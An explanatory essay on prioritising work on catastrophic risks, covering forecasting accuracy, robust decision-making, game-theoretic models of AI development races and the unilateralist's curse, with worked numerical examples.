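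The expected value of present work from the scenario where AI arrives early, relative to that from the scenario where it arrives late, can be estimated by multiplying three ratios: the chance of early arrival divided by the chance of late arrival, the usefulness of present work for early AI divided by its usefulness for late AI, and the total work done if AI is late divided by the total done if AI is early.

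The median estimates he collected from colleagues were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Early arrival was much less likely, but work on the early scenario was worth about 3.3 times as much as work on the late one because so few people would have time to contribute. A second model assumes that present work attracts future work, so that a 1 percent boost to a growing field persists. In this model, he multiplies 0.22 by 3, the estimated ratio of past work on the late scenario to past work on the early one, and gets 0.66. Work on the late scenario is then worth about 1.5 times as much.

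Cotton-Barratt concludes only that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar value and that people may be neglecting the early scenario. In the first model, combining the lowest estimates gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives about 150. The probabilities also date from 2015. Someone who now considers early and late arrival equally likely would get ratios of 15 from the first model and 3 from the second, both of which favour the early scenario. However, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that the future is likely to go better if AI arrives late, partly because institutions would have an easier time responding. Preventing a catastrophe would then save more in the late scenario.

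Other dangers change differently over time. *Timing of existential risk mitigation* describes asteroid risk as roughly constant, while climate change will probably do most of its damage later. A climate disaster within ten years would more likely come from unforeseen feedbacks than from accumulated emissions. Preparing for that disaster would take different work from cutting emissions, which is a reason to keep a portfolio of work that covers several periods.

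### How well long-range forecasts do

All these calculations rely on forecasts, and there is little systematic evidence on the accuracy of forecasts of ten years or more. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* observes that optimists mostly list old predictions that look prescient, while pessimists list famous failures. Testing such forecasts properly takes at least a decade.

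In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked small groups of specialists and other educated forecasters how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast secessions and border changes. The last of these questions had answers by 2022, and *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) compared the forecasts with the outcomes.

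The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 90 percent scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not, so lower is better. On nuclear proliferation, specialists averaged a Brier score of 0.034 and the others 0.057. When specialists put a country's chances above 50 percent, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. Specialists even beat a formula that assigned every country the average rate of change that later occurred, a figure nobody could have known in advance.

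On secessions and borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew about two and a half times as fast as forecasts looked further ahead. Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy, especially for 25-year forecasts.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. The 1988 study had 13 participants, 4 of them specialists, and the 1997 study had 34. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a chance, and they describe the period as placid. None of the questions concerned how a new technology would develop, which is what someone ranking research projects usually needs to know.

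Forecasts of unprecedented catastrophes are harder still to assess. In 1997, proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years at 11 percent on average, and the other forecasters put it at 18 percent. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but a single outcome cannot show whose probability was closer to the truth. Both groups gave about 40 percent for the next hundred years, so the specialists' record would not help anyone choose between those longer forecasts.

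Poor forecasts are especially damaging to rankings that multiply estimates together. Suppose each of the six main estimates behind the comparison of pathogen detection and vaccine delivery is typically wrong by a factor of three, in either direction and independently of the rest. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in six chance that vaccine delivery is actually the better choice, despite detection's 12.5-fold lead. A twofold lead would be wrong about 40 percent of the time. The method can still separate projects that differ enormously, but not those with similar estimated values.

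### Waiting to learn

People who cannot forecast well may still be able to learn before committing, as the company could by testing its soil microbe before releasing it. Economists call the advantage of keeping a choice open "option value," and Acemoglu and Lensman draw on it in their case for delay. Unlike the microbe trials, which were sure to give an answer, real research may not give one.

Suppose a gene drive, a genetic change designed to spread through a wild population, would suppress the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but nobody could recall it after release. There is a 70 percent chance that it does 60 units of good in each of two periods and a 30 percent chance that it does 100 units of harm in each. The average is 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12 per period, so releasing it now is worth 24 over both.

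If the government waits one period and learns whether the gene drive is beneficial, it will release it only if it is, which is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42. If it learns nothing and releases the gene drive anyway, the second period is worth only 12. With a chance q of a clear answer, waiting is worth 12 + 30q, which exceeds 24 only when q is above 40 percent. This method is less vulnerable to poor foresight than a ranking based on long-range forecasts, because the government has to judge how likely the research is to succeed but doesn't have to predict the answer.

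Waiting can also do irreversible harm. If the gene drive is safe, the malaria deaths it could have prevented in the first period are permanent. Option value favours whichever course leaves more good choices open. Sometimes that means acting early, for example by preserving an endangered species or training scientists whose skills would take decades to replace.

### Policies for many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation proposed a method called robust decision-making for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts look for a policy that does tolerably well across a wide range of futures instead of the best policy for the most likely one. They usually simulate thousands of futures, but a small invented example shows the steps.

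First, the analysts list possible futures and candidate policies. A health ministry might consider a vaccine stockpile, a detection network and a mixture of the two. The analysts then estimate how each policy would perform in each future.

| | Familiar virus | Unfamiliar virus | Engineered pathogen | No pandemic | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpile | 90 | 10 | 10 | −20 | 70 |
| Network | 30 | 80 | 70 | −30 | 60 |
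| Mixture | 65 | 60 | 50 | −25 | 25 |

Next, they calculate regret, the gap between a policy's result and the best available result in the same future. Against an unfamiliar virus, the stockpile scores 10 and the network scores 80, so the stockpile's regret is 70. The mixture is never the best policy, but its regret is never more than 25. If all four futures were equally likely, the network and the mixture would both average 37.5, and a small change in the probabilities could put either one ahead.

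The analysts then look for what would make the mixture a poor choice. If the other three futures are equally likely, the stockpile has the higher average only when the chance of a familiar virus exceeds about 53 percent. Officials therefore need only judge whether the probability is above or below that figure. Finally, the analysts search for futures in which the mixture fails badly, such as one where a later government cuts its funding. They revise the policy and test it again. They often add a signpost, an agreed sign that conditions have changed, and specify what the government should do when it appears. For instance, if the network found evidence of engineered pathogens, the ministry could move money out of the stockpile.

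This method works well when probabilities are unreliable, but analysts can only test policies against the futures they think to list. Adding a far-fetched future can also change which policy has the smallest maximum regret, so someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. The performance figures are themselves forecasts, though they only have to be accurate enough to identify serious failures.

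### Governing a technology while it is still changing

Governments can also try to influence a technology while researchers are still developing it. The OECD's *Emerging technology governance* (2023) calls this anticipatory governance. It argues that predicting a technology's path is difficult or even impossible, but that exploring possible paths can give governments more policies to choose from. It organises the approach into values, design criteria and tools. Technology assessment helps officials anticipate effects, public engagement brings in people whom innovators usually leave out, and voluntary standards and codes are easier to revise than laws. In 2024, the OECD developed this into a *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* with five elements: guiding values, strategic intelligence, stakeholder engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation.

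These proposals describe a process but include no ranking of technologies and no rule for when to stop one. They also provide little evidence that the process improves long-run outcomes. Such evidence would be hard to collect for the same reasons that long-range forecasts are hard to test. Their main advantage when foresight is poor is that they assume governments will need to change course.

The Rathenau Instituut wants governments to apply the precautionary principle from the start of research. Governments in the European Union now use it mainly as a safety net, to restrict a product when they have reasonable grounds for concern. The institute would make funders consider risks earlier and pay for critical research, as the Dutch nanotechnology programme NanoNext did with its compulsory research on risk. It also expects fewer unforeseen risks from programmes that set out to solve a social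 problem. CFCs are a counterexample, since manufacturers adopted them partly to make refrigerators safer.

Precaution has risks of its own. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids inaction as well as action whenever both could cause serious harm. The Rathenau Instituut asks whether new forms of nuclear energy deserve much money, given their risks and the progress of solar power. But a country that gives up reactors before it has a clean replacement may burn more coal, which also kills people through pollution.

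Early precautions are easiest to defend when little is lost if the fear turns out to be wrong. The institute suggested that governments could have encouraged companies to research biodegradable plastics. If plastic waste had proved harmless, the research would have wasted some money, whereas an early ban would have deprived people of a cheap, light material that had no good substitute for many uses.

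## Why competitors race when all would gain from going slower

A company may know which precautions its technology needs and still skip them because it expects a rival to skip them too. The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game describe the basic problem. But players in those games have only two choices, so the games can't show how far competitors will cut their precautions, or how much one competitor achieves by slowing down alone. Several researchers have built more detailed models that can, mostly about AI.

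### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI avoids disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

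A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI itself and 1 − e if another team does. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. When e is 0, teams don't care who wins, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is 2, the gap in skill between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions.

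Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. For each unit of safety a team gives up, its chance of winning rises by 1/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where s is the safety level the teams share. The cost is that its AI becomes more likely to fail, but this matters only if the team wins, which with n teams has a probability of 1/n. Gain and cost balance at

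s = µ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if this is more than 1. With µ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent. Extra teams raise the danger because each is less likely to win, and therefore less likely to pay for its own recklessness.

Now suppose that every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team always wins, but it has to discourage the runner-up from overtaking it. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety level below the leader's by more than the gap in their capabilities. The leader cuts precautions until overtaking is no longer worthwhile for the runner-up, which happens when the leader's safety level equals the gap divided by e. The risk of disaster therefore rises as the gap narrows. If the gap is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk is 70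 percent.

In the intermediate case, each team knows only its own capability. Strong teams expect to be ahead and take more care, while weak teams take more risks. The table shows the risk of disaster, calculated from the formulas with µ set to 2.

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
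| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More information and more teams usually raise the risk, but there are exceptions. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and µ (how much skill matters) at 1, the risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know each other's. Extra teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and enmity still at 0.5, the risk is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is rarely weak.

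### When rivals can respond

Teams in this model choose their precautions once and cannot react to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead study two firms that can at any moment change how fast their capabilities grow, from a complete pause to a maximum rate. A safety threshold rises at a constant fraction g of that maximum. The firms are safe while both their capabilities are at or below the threshold, but once the leader exceeds it, both face a hazard that could permanently end their profits.

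A firm races if it develops at full speed and paces if it stays level with the safety threshold. The word "pacing" echoes a September 2026 proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by 20 percent and lowers its rival's by 10 percent, and that the safety threshold rises at half the maximum speed of development. Each firm's profits then grow by 10 percent a year if both race and by 5 percent if both pace. Suppose also that the hazard is the same however far development goes above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold, three situations can arise.

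| Hazard above the threshold | What can last | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5 percent a year | Only racing | Racing adds 5 points of growth to both firms' profits, more than the danger takes away |
| Between 5 and 10 percent | Racing or pacing | Both prefer to pace together, but slowing down alone costs a firm 10 points of growth |
| Above 10 percent | Only pacing | The leader gains by slowing down even if its rival keeps racing |

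In general, the lower boundary is (1 − g) × (α − β) and the upper boundary is (1 − g) × α, where α is the effect of a firm's development on its own profits and β is the harm to its rival's profits. The leader can gain by slowing down alone because its own position determines the danger as long as it stays ahead.

At a hazard of 7 percent, the firms face something close to an assurance game. Below 5 percent, both firms profit more from racing than from permanent pacing, so racing is not a collective action failure between them. Everyone else may still lose, because the firms count only their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they also counted society's losses.

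Faster safety research also helps. If safety advanced at 80 percent of the maximum speed, the boundaries would fall to 2 and 4 percent, because the firms would gain less from racing. But if capabilities are already far above the threshold, the firms would lose so much by waiting for safety to catch up that they may keep racing, even at a hazard where they would have paced from the beginning.

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after developing it, a firm can race unobserved and build a lead that its rival never closes. With the same growth figures and a discount rate of 15 percent a year, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing. That delay is about one year if the hazard is 5.5 percent, 2.1 years at 6 percent and 4.7 years at 7 percent. Below 5 percent,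 no delay is short enough, and above 10 percent, firms can sustain pacing whatever the delay.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information usually raises the danger, but they model a different kind of information. Their teams learn how close the race is, which gives the leader a reason to cut corners, and because each team chooses only once, none can respond if a rival does so. Fudenberg and Koh's firms learn whether a rival is keeping to a safe pace, and each holds back partly because it expects the other to respond if it speeds up. An inspector might therefore do more good by confirming that a company is keeping to an agreed speed than by publishing how capable its latest system is, though it may be hard to reveal one without the other.

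### The prize and the shared danger

A firm that slows down falls behind its rivals and makes them safer. Both effects discourage restraint, because the first hurts the firm and the firm ignores the second, which benefits its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much each effect contributes.

In this model, three AI labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their systems more capable. The race covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering of AI systems and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a commercial prize. A lab is 2.5 times as likely to win as a rival that finishes a year later.

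Delay makes the labs safer because safety research continues in the meantime. Let V be the amount by which a one-month delay by all three labs reduces the total hazard over the takeoff period. Under a common rule on research, they all delay together, so none falls behind the others. The only cost is that profits arrive a month later, which Gan puts at 0.25 percent of their value. Delay is worthwhile for the labs as long as V is at least 0.25 percent.

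A lab that delays alone also loses this 0.25 percent, plus another 2.5 percent because it becomes less likely to win the prize. Its delay makes only its own research safer, which removes a third of V. It will therefore slow down only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, or V is at least about 8.3 percent. That is 33 times the threshold under a common rule.

| | V needed to justify delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
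|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Under the common rule, the labs almost stop capability research. They finish in under six years only because their computing power doubles every six months. If the rule could delay them by at most a year, the best possible result would be a takeoff of 30 months with a 47 percent risk.

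How much each force contributes to the risk depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest for the prize first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the total fall under the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first cuts it to 33 percent, which leaves the contest responsible for only 39 percent of the total fall. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 percent. The two forces reinforce each other, because a lab that counts only a third of the danger will accept three times as much of it for the same gain from speed.

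In Gan's model, more labs make the race faster, as they usually do in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Two labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research and run a 53 percent risk. Four would spend 95 percent, the most Gan's model allows, and run an 81 percent risk. Gan assumes here that the industry is equally dangerous at a given pace however many labs it has, so the whole increase comes from stronger competition.

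### How far to trust the numbers

These figures describe a scenario. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent risk at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured how much a head start improves a lab's chance of winning, so Gan chooses a value that makes racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest's importance therefore depends partly on that choice. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, the contest's average contribution falls to 44 percent, and the hazard externality becomes the larger cause.

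The calibration fails for some inputs. If a full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value for the head start makes labs settle at one half. If Gan keeps the original head start, they race at the 95 percent limit. The calibration also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, because labs would then spend more than half even if speed had no effect on the prize. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, uncomfortably close to that threshold, though they don't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which would probably be more dangerous than AI development in general.

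The assumption that safety research makes progress during a delay matters even more. If it made none, waiting would only prolong the exposure to danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down. The common rule also maximises only the labs' joint value, which leaves out what customers lose by waiting for better AI and what everyone else loses in a catastrophe.

### One lab's restraint, audits and open research

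Suppose one lab cuts its capability research to the 0.06 percent it would spend under the common rule, and its two rivals are free to respond. The rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, only about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. If the one lab instead cuts to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three labs made that cut.

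Mandatory safety work reduces the risk, but labs offset part of the benefit by delaying less. If every lab must devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety instead of 5 percent, each month of delay removes less danger, so labs have less reason to wait. They put all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety requirement and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4.1 percent. Gan concludes that audits without a speed limit, such as those in the White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026, would not stop the race.

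A more surprising result is that complete openness slows the labs to the pace they would set under a common rule. If every lab publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead, so speed no longer helps a lab win the prize. Because all the labs work from the same research, a lab that adds to it raises the danger and brings the finish date forward equally for all of them. Each lab therefore weighs the full danger against an earlier finish, as the labs would if they decided together.

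Real openness would fall short of this. Labs publish late and keep some research to themselves, which restores part of the advantage of speed. Foreign rivals can also read what is published. The catastrophe in Gan's model is a loss of control over AI, so the model leaves out people who would use published research to do harm. Barnett and Scher are concerned that open release could help someone build biological weapons, a risk that would count against openness even if openness ended the race.

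### People and language models in a race game

There is little direct evidence about how people behave in such races. Domingos and Han, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants play companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in every round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round.

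The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100, or the two split it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60 percent maximum faced a 30 percent risk.

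Domingos and Han had expected that a higher maximum would make players more careful and that a separate test of attitudes to risk would predict who took chances. The results from 338 participants supported neither prediction. Players were about as reckless with a 90 percent maximum as with 60 percent. In analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was an Unsafe choice by the opponent in the previous round. When the players were level and a participant had just played Safe, an Unsafe choice by the opponent in that round raised the participant's odds of switching to Unsafe by about 80 percent.

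The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, each additional step of lead lowered a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. But this effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For participants who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

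Every pair in the experiment competed, so it can't show how careful people would have been without a rival. A player's recklessness also endangered nobody else, so the results bear on competition for a prize but not on the shared danger that is a large part of the models. The results do support the idea that players respond to each other's behaviour, which can spread recklessness as well as restraint.

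Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared their choices with the existing human data. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Among the seven models, the figure ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33 percent. People's sequences of choices also varied much more than any single model's.

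In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe more often when it was last (33 percent) than when it was leading (20 percent). But when the instructions described the company's executive as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe less often when last (50 percent) than when leading (63 percent). The models may also not have tracked their position correctly. Pham and colleagues found that another model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time. Experiments like this are therefore poor evidence of how companies run by people would behave.

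### Whether the race is worth winning

Katzke and Futerman think that a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. A state would race mainly because it believes superintelligence would give it a decisive military advantage. They argue that if this belief is correct, a rival has a strong reason to attack before it loses, and hurried developers are more likely to lose control of the system. A government that won would hold enough power to threaten its own country's democracy. A state that understood these dangers would be in an assurance game, because it would prefer mutual restraint even to a race it expected to win.

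In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion from an equally large danger. Tan considers two players already racing towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental task a person can. Suppose that deployment has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in which each player loses 10,000, and that otherwise whoever deploys first gains 100. If a player waits, its rival deploys, and the player's expected result is −3,000. If it deploys first, its expected result is 0.7 × 100 − 3,000 = −2,930. Deploying is better by 70, and would still be if each player's loss were a million, because the player faces the same risk of catastrophe either way. Tan calls such situations a "suicide region", since each player deploys even though it expects a loss.

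The catastrophe cancels out only because the rival will deploy at the same risk no matter what the player does. If waiting would lead the rival to wait too, the player could avoid the 3,000 loss by waiting. Tan accepts that a large shared danger can make cooperation stable before a race begins, as Abraham, Kavner and Moon found in a 2025 model. But Tan assumes that by the deployment stage neither player expects the other to stop. Katzke and Futerman's view is therefore more plausible early on, while states can still observe and respond to each other, and Tan's is more plausible once each believes the other is committed. Fudenberg and Koh's model allows for both beliefs, since at an intermediate hazard each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

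Being first may also be worth less than competitors think. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell and colleagues point out that companies entering a market late can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. In some industries, these advantages outweigh those of being first. AI development may also have no finish line, in which case a company that loses the lead could regain it. Competitors would still want to stay ahead, but a company with a large lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

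### Changing the payoffs

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation between developers more likely, and each corresponds to a term in their rule for when cooperating is the better choice. Trust raises p, the chance that the other side cooperates. The other four are large gains from cooperating together (a), a small loss from cooperating alone (b), a small gain from taking advantage of a partner (c) and a large loss when both defect (d). In the assurance game with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 3, a state had to be 75 percent confident that its partner would cooperate. If the payoff for taking advantage fell from 3 to 2, 60 percent would be enough. If instead the payoff when both defect fell from 3 to 1, 50 percent would be enough.

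Ordinary markets already reward some safety, since a company that sells unsafe products can lose customers and be sued. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice bears the cost itself. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. The supplier may spend too little, because its fees don't capture the full value of a safer model.

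A minimum safety standard raises spending in Tsoy's model, although a strict one might slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers minor errors but not catastrophes. The incentives Askell and colleagues describe also weaken as the danger grows. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex AI system themselves, and many of the people a serious accident would harm are not customers.

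Tan would make developers legally liable for unsafe deployment. In the two-player model, the liability must reach twice each player's loss from a catastrophe, because both players suffer that loss. No company could pay that much after a global disaster, and nobody could collect it after extinction. Tan replies that a developer can't know beforehand whether a failure would be total, so it would still fear liability for a smaller disaster that left courts and creditors in place. This might deter a cautious company, but a larger penalty would do little to deter one that already expected any serious accident to bankrupt it.

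Tan's other proposal is to share the prize, for example through a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to give up part of any exceptionally large profits. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, sharing lowers enmity. Suppose that losing a two-team race is worth nothing, so e is 1. If the teams then agree that the winner will give the loser a third of its gains, the loser gets half as much as the winner keeps, and e falls to 0.5. With µ at 2 and all capabilities known, the risk of disaster falls from 42 to 23 percent.

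Gan's model gives a similar result. If the prize makes up a quarter of the labs' combined value instead of half, and a head start matters as much as before, the risk from racing falls from 75 to 49 percent. The risk stays high because sharing the prize doesn't make any lab account for the harm it does to others. The losers also have to believe that the winner will share. That is plausible if the prize is a commercial lead worth billions, which a court could divide. It is much less plausible for the decisive military advantage that Katzke and Futerman describe, because the winner would be strong enough to break its promise.

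## Why one mistaken or careless actor can be enough

Sharing the prize gives rivals less reason to hurry, but even someone with no rival can take a dangerous step. In 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier in Australia, imported one or two dozen European rabbits, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and only one had to misjudge the danger for this damage to happen.

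Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse. If several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, and each relies on its own judgement, they will take harmful steps too often, even when all of them care only about the common good.

### How separate judgements add up

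Suppose a step would do more harm than good, and each of n actors has a chance p of wrongly judging it beneficial. Each avoids the mistake with probability 1 − p. If their errors are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each actor independently has a 5 percent chance of making a mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is 23 percent with 5 actors and 64 percent with 20, even though the actors in the larger group are just as careful.

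Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that any one actor takes the step, from the size of people's errors. Each actor's estimate is the true value of the step plus a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, about 16 percent of actors will think the step is beneficial. With four actors, there is about a 50 percent chance that someone takes it. If the true value is −3, the chance is below 3 percent even with 20 actors. The unilateralist's curse is therefore worst for steps whose harm is small compared with people's uncertainty about it. This can include a potential catastrophe if people are uncertain enough.

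Auctions have a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The bidders' average estimate of an item's worth may be accurate, but the highest bidder wins and has probably overestimated it. In the same way, the most optimistic actor decides whether a step happens.

If every actor has a veto, the most pessimistic one decides instead. Suppose a good treaty needs 20 countries to ratify it, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly refusing. The treaty then has a 64 percent chance of failing, so the curse can also block agreements meant to prevent harmful steps.

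### Shared errors and visible choices

Actors who rely on the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. If 20 actors all follow one study, the chance that at least one of them takes a harmful step is no higher than for a single actor. Most real cases probably lie between this and fully independent mistakes. Suppose a shared study misleads everyone 4 percent of the time, and otherwise each actor has a 1 percent chance of making its own mistake. Each actor is still wrong about 5 percent of the time, but the chance that at least one of 20 takes the harmful step is 21 percent, compared with 64 percent if their mistakes were independent. However, shared evidence also makes it less useful for actors to consult one another, because an error in the study misleads them all.

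A general bias towards optimism is a separate problem, because it can make even a single actor likely to go ahead with something harmful (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013, *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper).

Actors who can see one another's choices can learn from them. Suppose a step is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each actor judges correctly 95 percent of the time. An actor who thinks the step is good should be 95 percent confident. If it learns that another actor independently considered the step and decided against it, its confidence should fall to 50 percent. A second such refusal should lower its confidence to 5 percent.

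People rarely announce what they have decided not to do. An actor may also have held back from a step because it lacked money or because someone else held back first, and neither reason is evidence that the step is harmful. Seeing the first actor take the step can make matters worse if others conclude that it is safe.

### Three remedies

The most direct remedy is for the actors to share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This can be slow, and they may not know who the others are. Sometimes sharing the information is itself dangerous, as when scientists disagree about whether to publish a discovery that could help someone make a weapon. The actors may also still disagree after hearing all the arguments.

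An actor who cannot consult the others can still take them into account. Its decision to act makes a difference only if everyone else has held back, so it should evaluate the step on the assumption that all the others judged it less favourably. It should therefore require a larger estimated benefit before acting. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, a lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0, but one of two actors should require 0.54, and one of four should require 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people wrongly think of the curse as a flaw of collective action that affects all actors, however rational they are. However, few people have numerical estimates to adjust or know how many others could act.

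The remaining remedy is to let the group decide, whatever each member privately believes. Actors might follow existing laws and customs, hold a majority vote, or act only if they think a majority would approve. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They kept to the pause until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar in California produced safety guidelines.

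The table applies these remedies to five actors with independent errors of the same size as before.

| Rule | Harmful step (value −1) goes ahead | Beneficial step (value 1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Over 99% |
| Each acts only if its estimate exceeds 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One chosen actor decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone acts on the average estimate | 1% | 99% |

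Someone also has to decide who belongs to the group. If scientists defer to national laws, the most permissive country decides for everyone. A vote among those able to take the step leaves out people who never developed the ability because they thought the step was a bad idea, which biases the result towards acting. It may also leave out millions of people who would suffer the consequences.

None of these rules prevents accidents. If 20 laboratories each have a 5 percent chance of leaking a pathogen, the chance of at least one leak is 64 percent, even if they all agree on what research to do. Reducing that chance requires safer laboratories or fewer of them.

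### When the minority is right

These rules seem to have almost no downside in the table because most of its actors judge correctly. Suppose instead that a step is beneficial but unpopular, so each of five actors has only a 40 percent chance of recognising its value. The chance that someone takes the step is 92 percent if they act separately, but only 32 percent if they decide by majority vote.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret study of American involvement in Vietnam. Most of the people who had access to the papers presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have stopped him. A vote that included the American public might have favored the leak.

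Bostrom and colleagues concede that following their principle throughout history might not have made the world better, since much progress has come from mavericks. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* bases its objection on this concession. One reply is that people remember successful mavericks and forget the failures. Another is that scholars in the past deferred too much to authority, and the curse happened to offset this. If people are still too deferential, removing the curse without also reducing deference would make things worse.

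The 2013 version also suggests that humanity may have been lucky, because centuries of separate innovations might amount to one large gamble on science that happened to succeed. A good record would then be weak evidence about the next step, especially if a failure could be permanent and worldwide. Deference is easier to justify for a step like that than for one where others could correct a mistake.

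### Weakest efforts and best efforts

The effect of adding more actors also depends on how their efforts combine. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what everyone contributes. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) describes public goods whose amount depends instead on the smallest contribution or the largest. Scott Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) applies the same distinctions to international problems, including smallpox and asteroids.

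| What determines the result | Example |
|---|---|
| The sum of efforts | Cutting carbon dioxide emissions |
| The weakest effort | Eradicating smallpox, which could have spread again from any country that still had it |
| The single best effort | Deflecting an asteroid |

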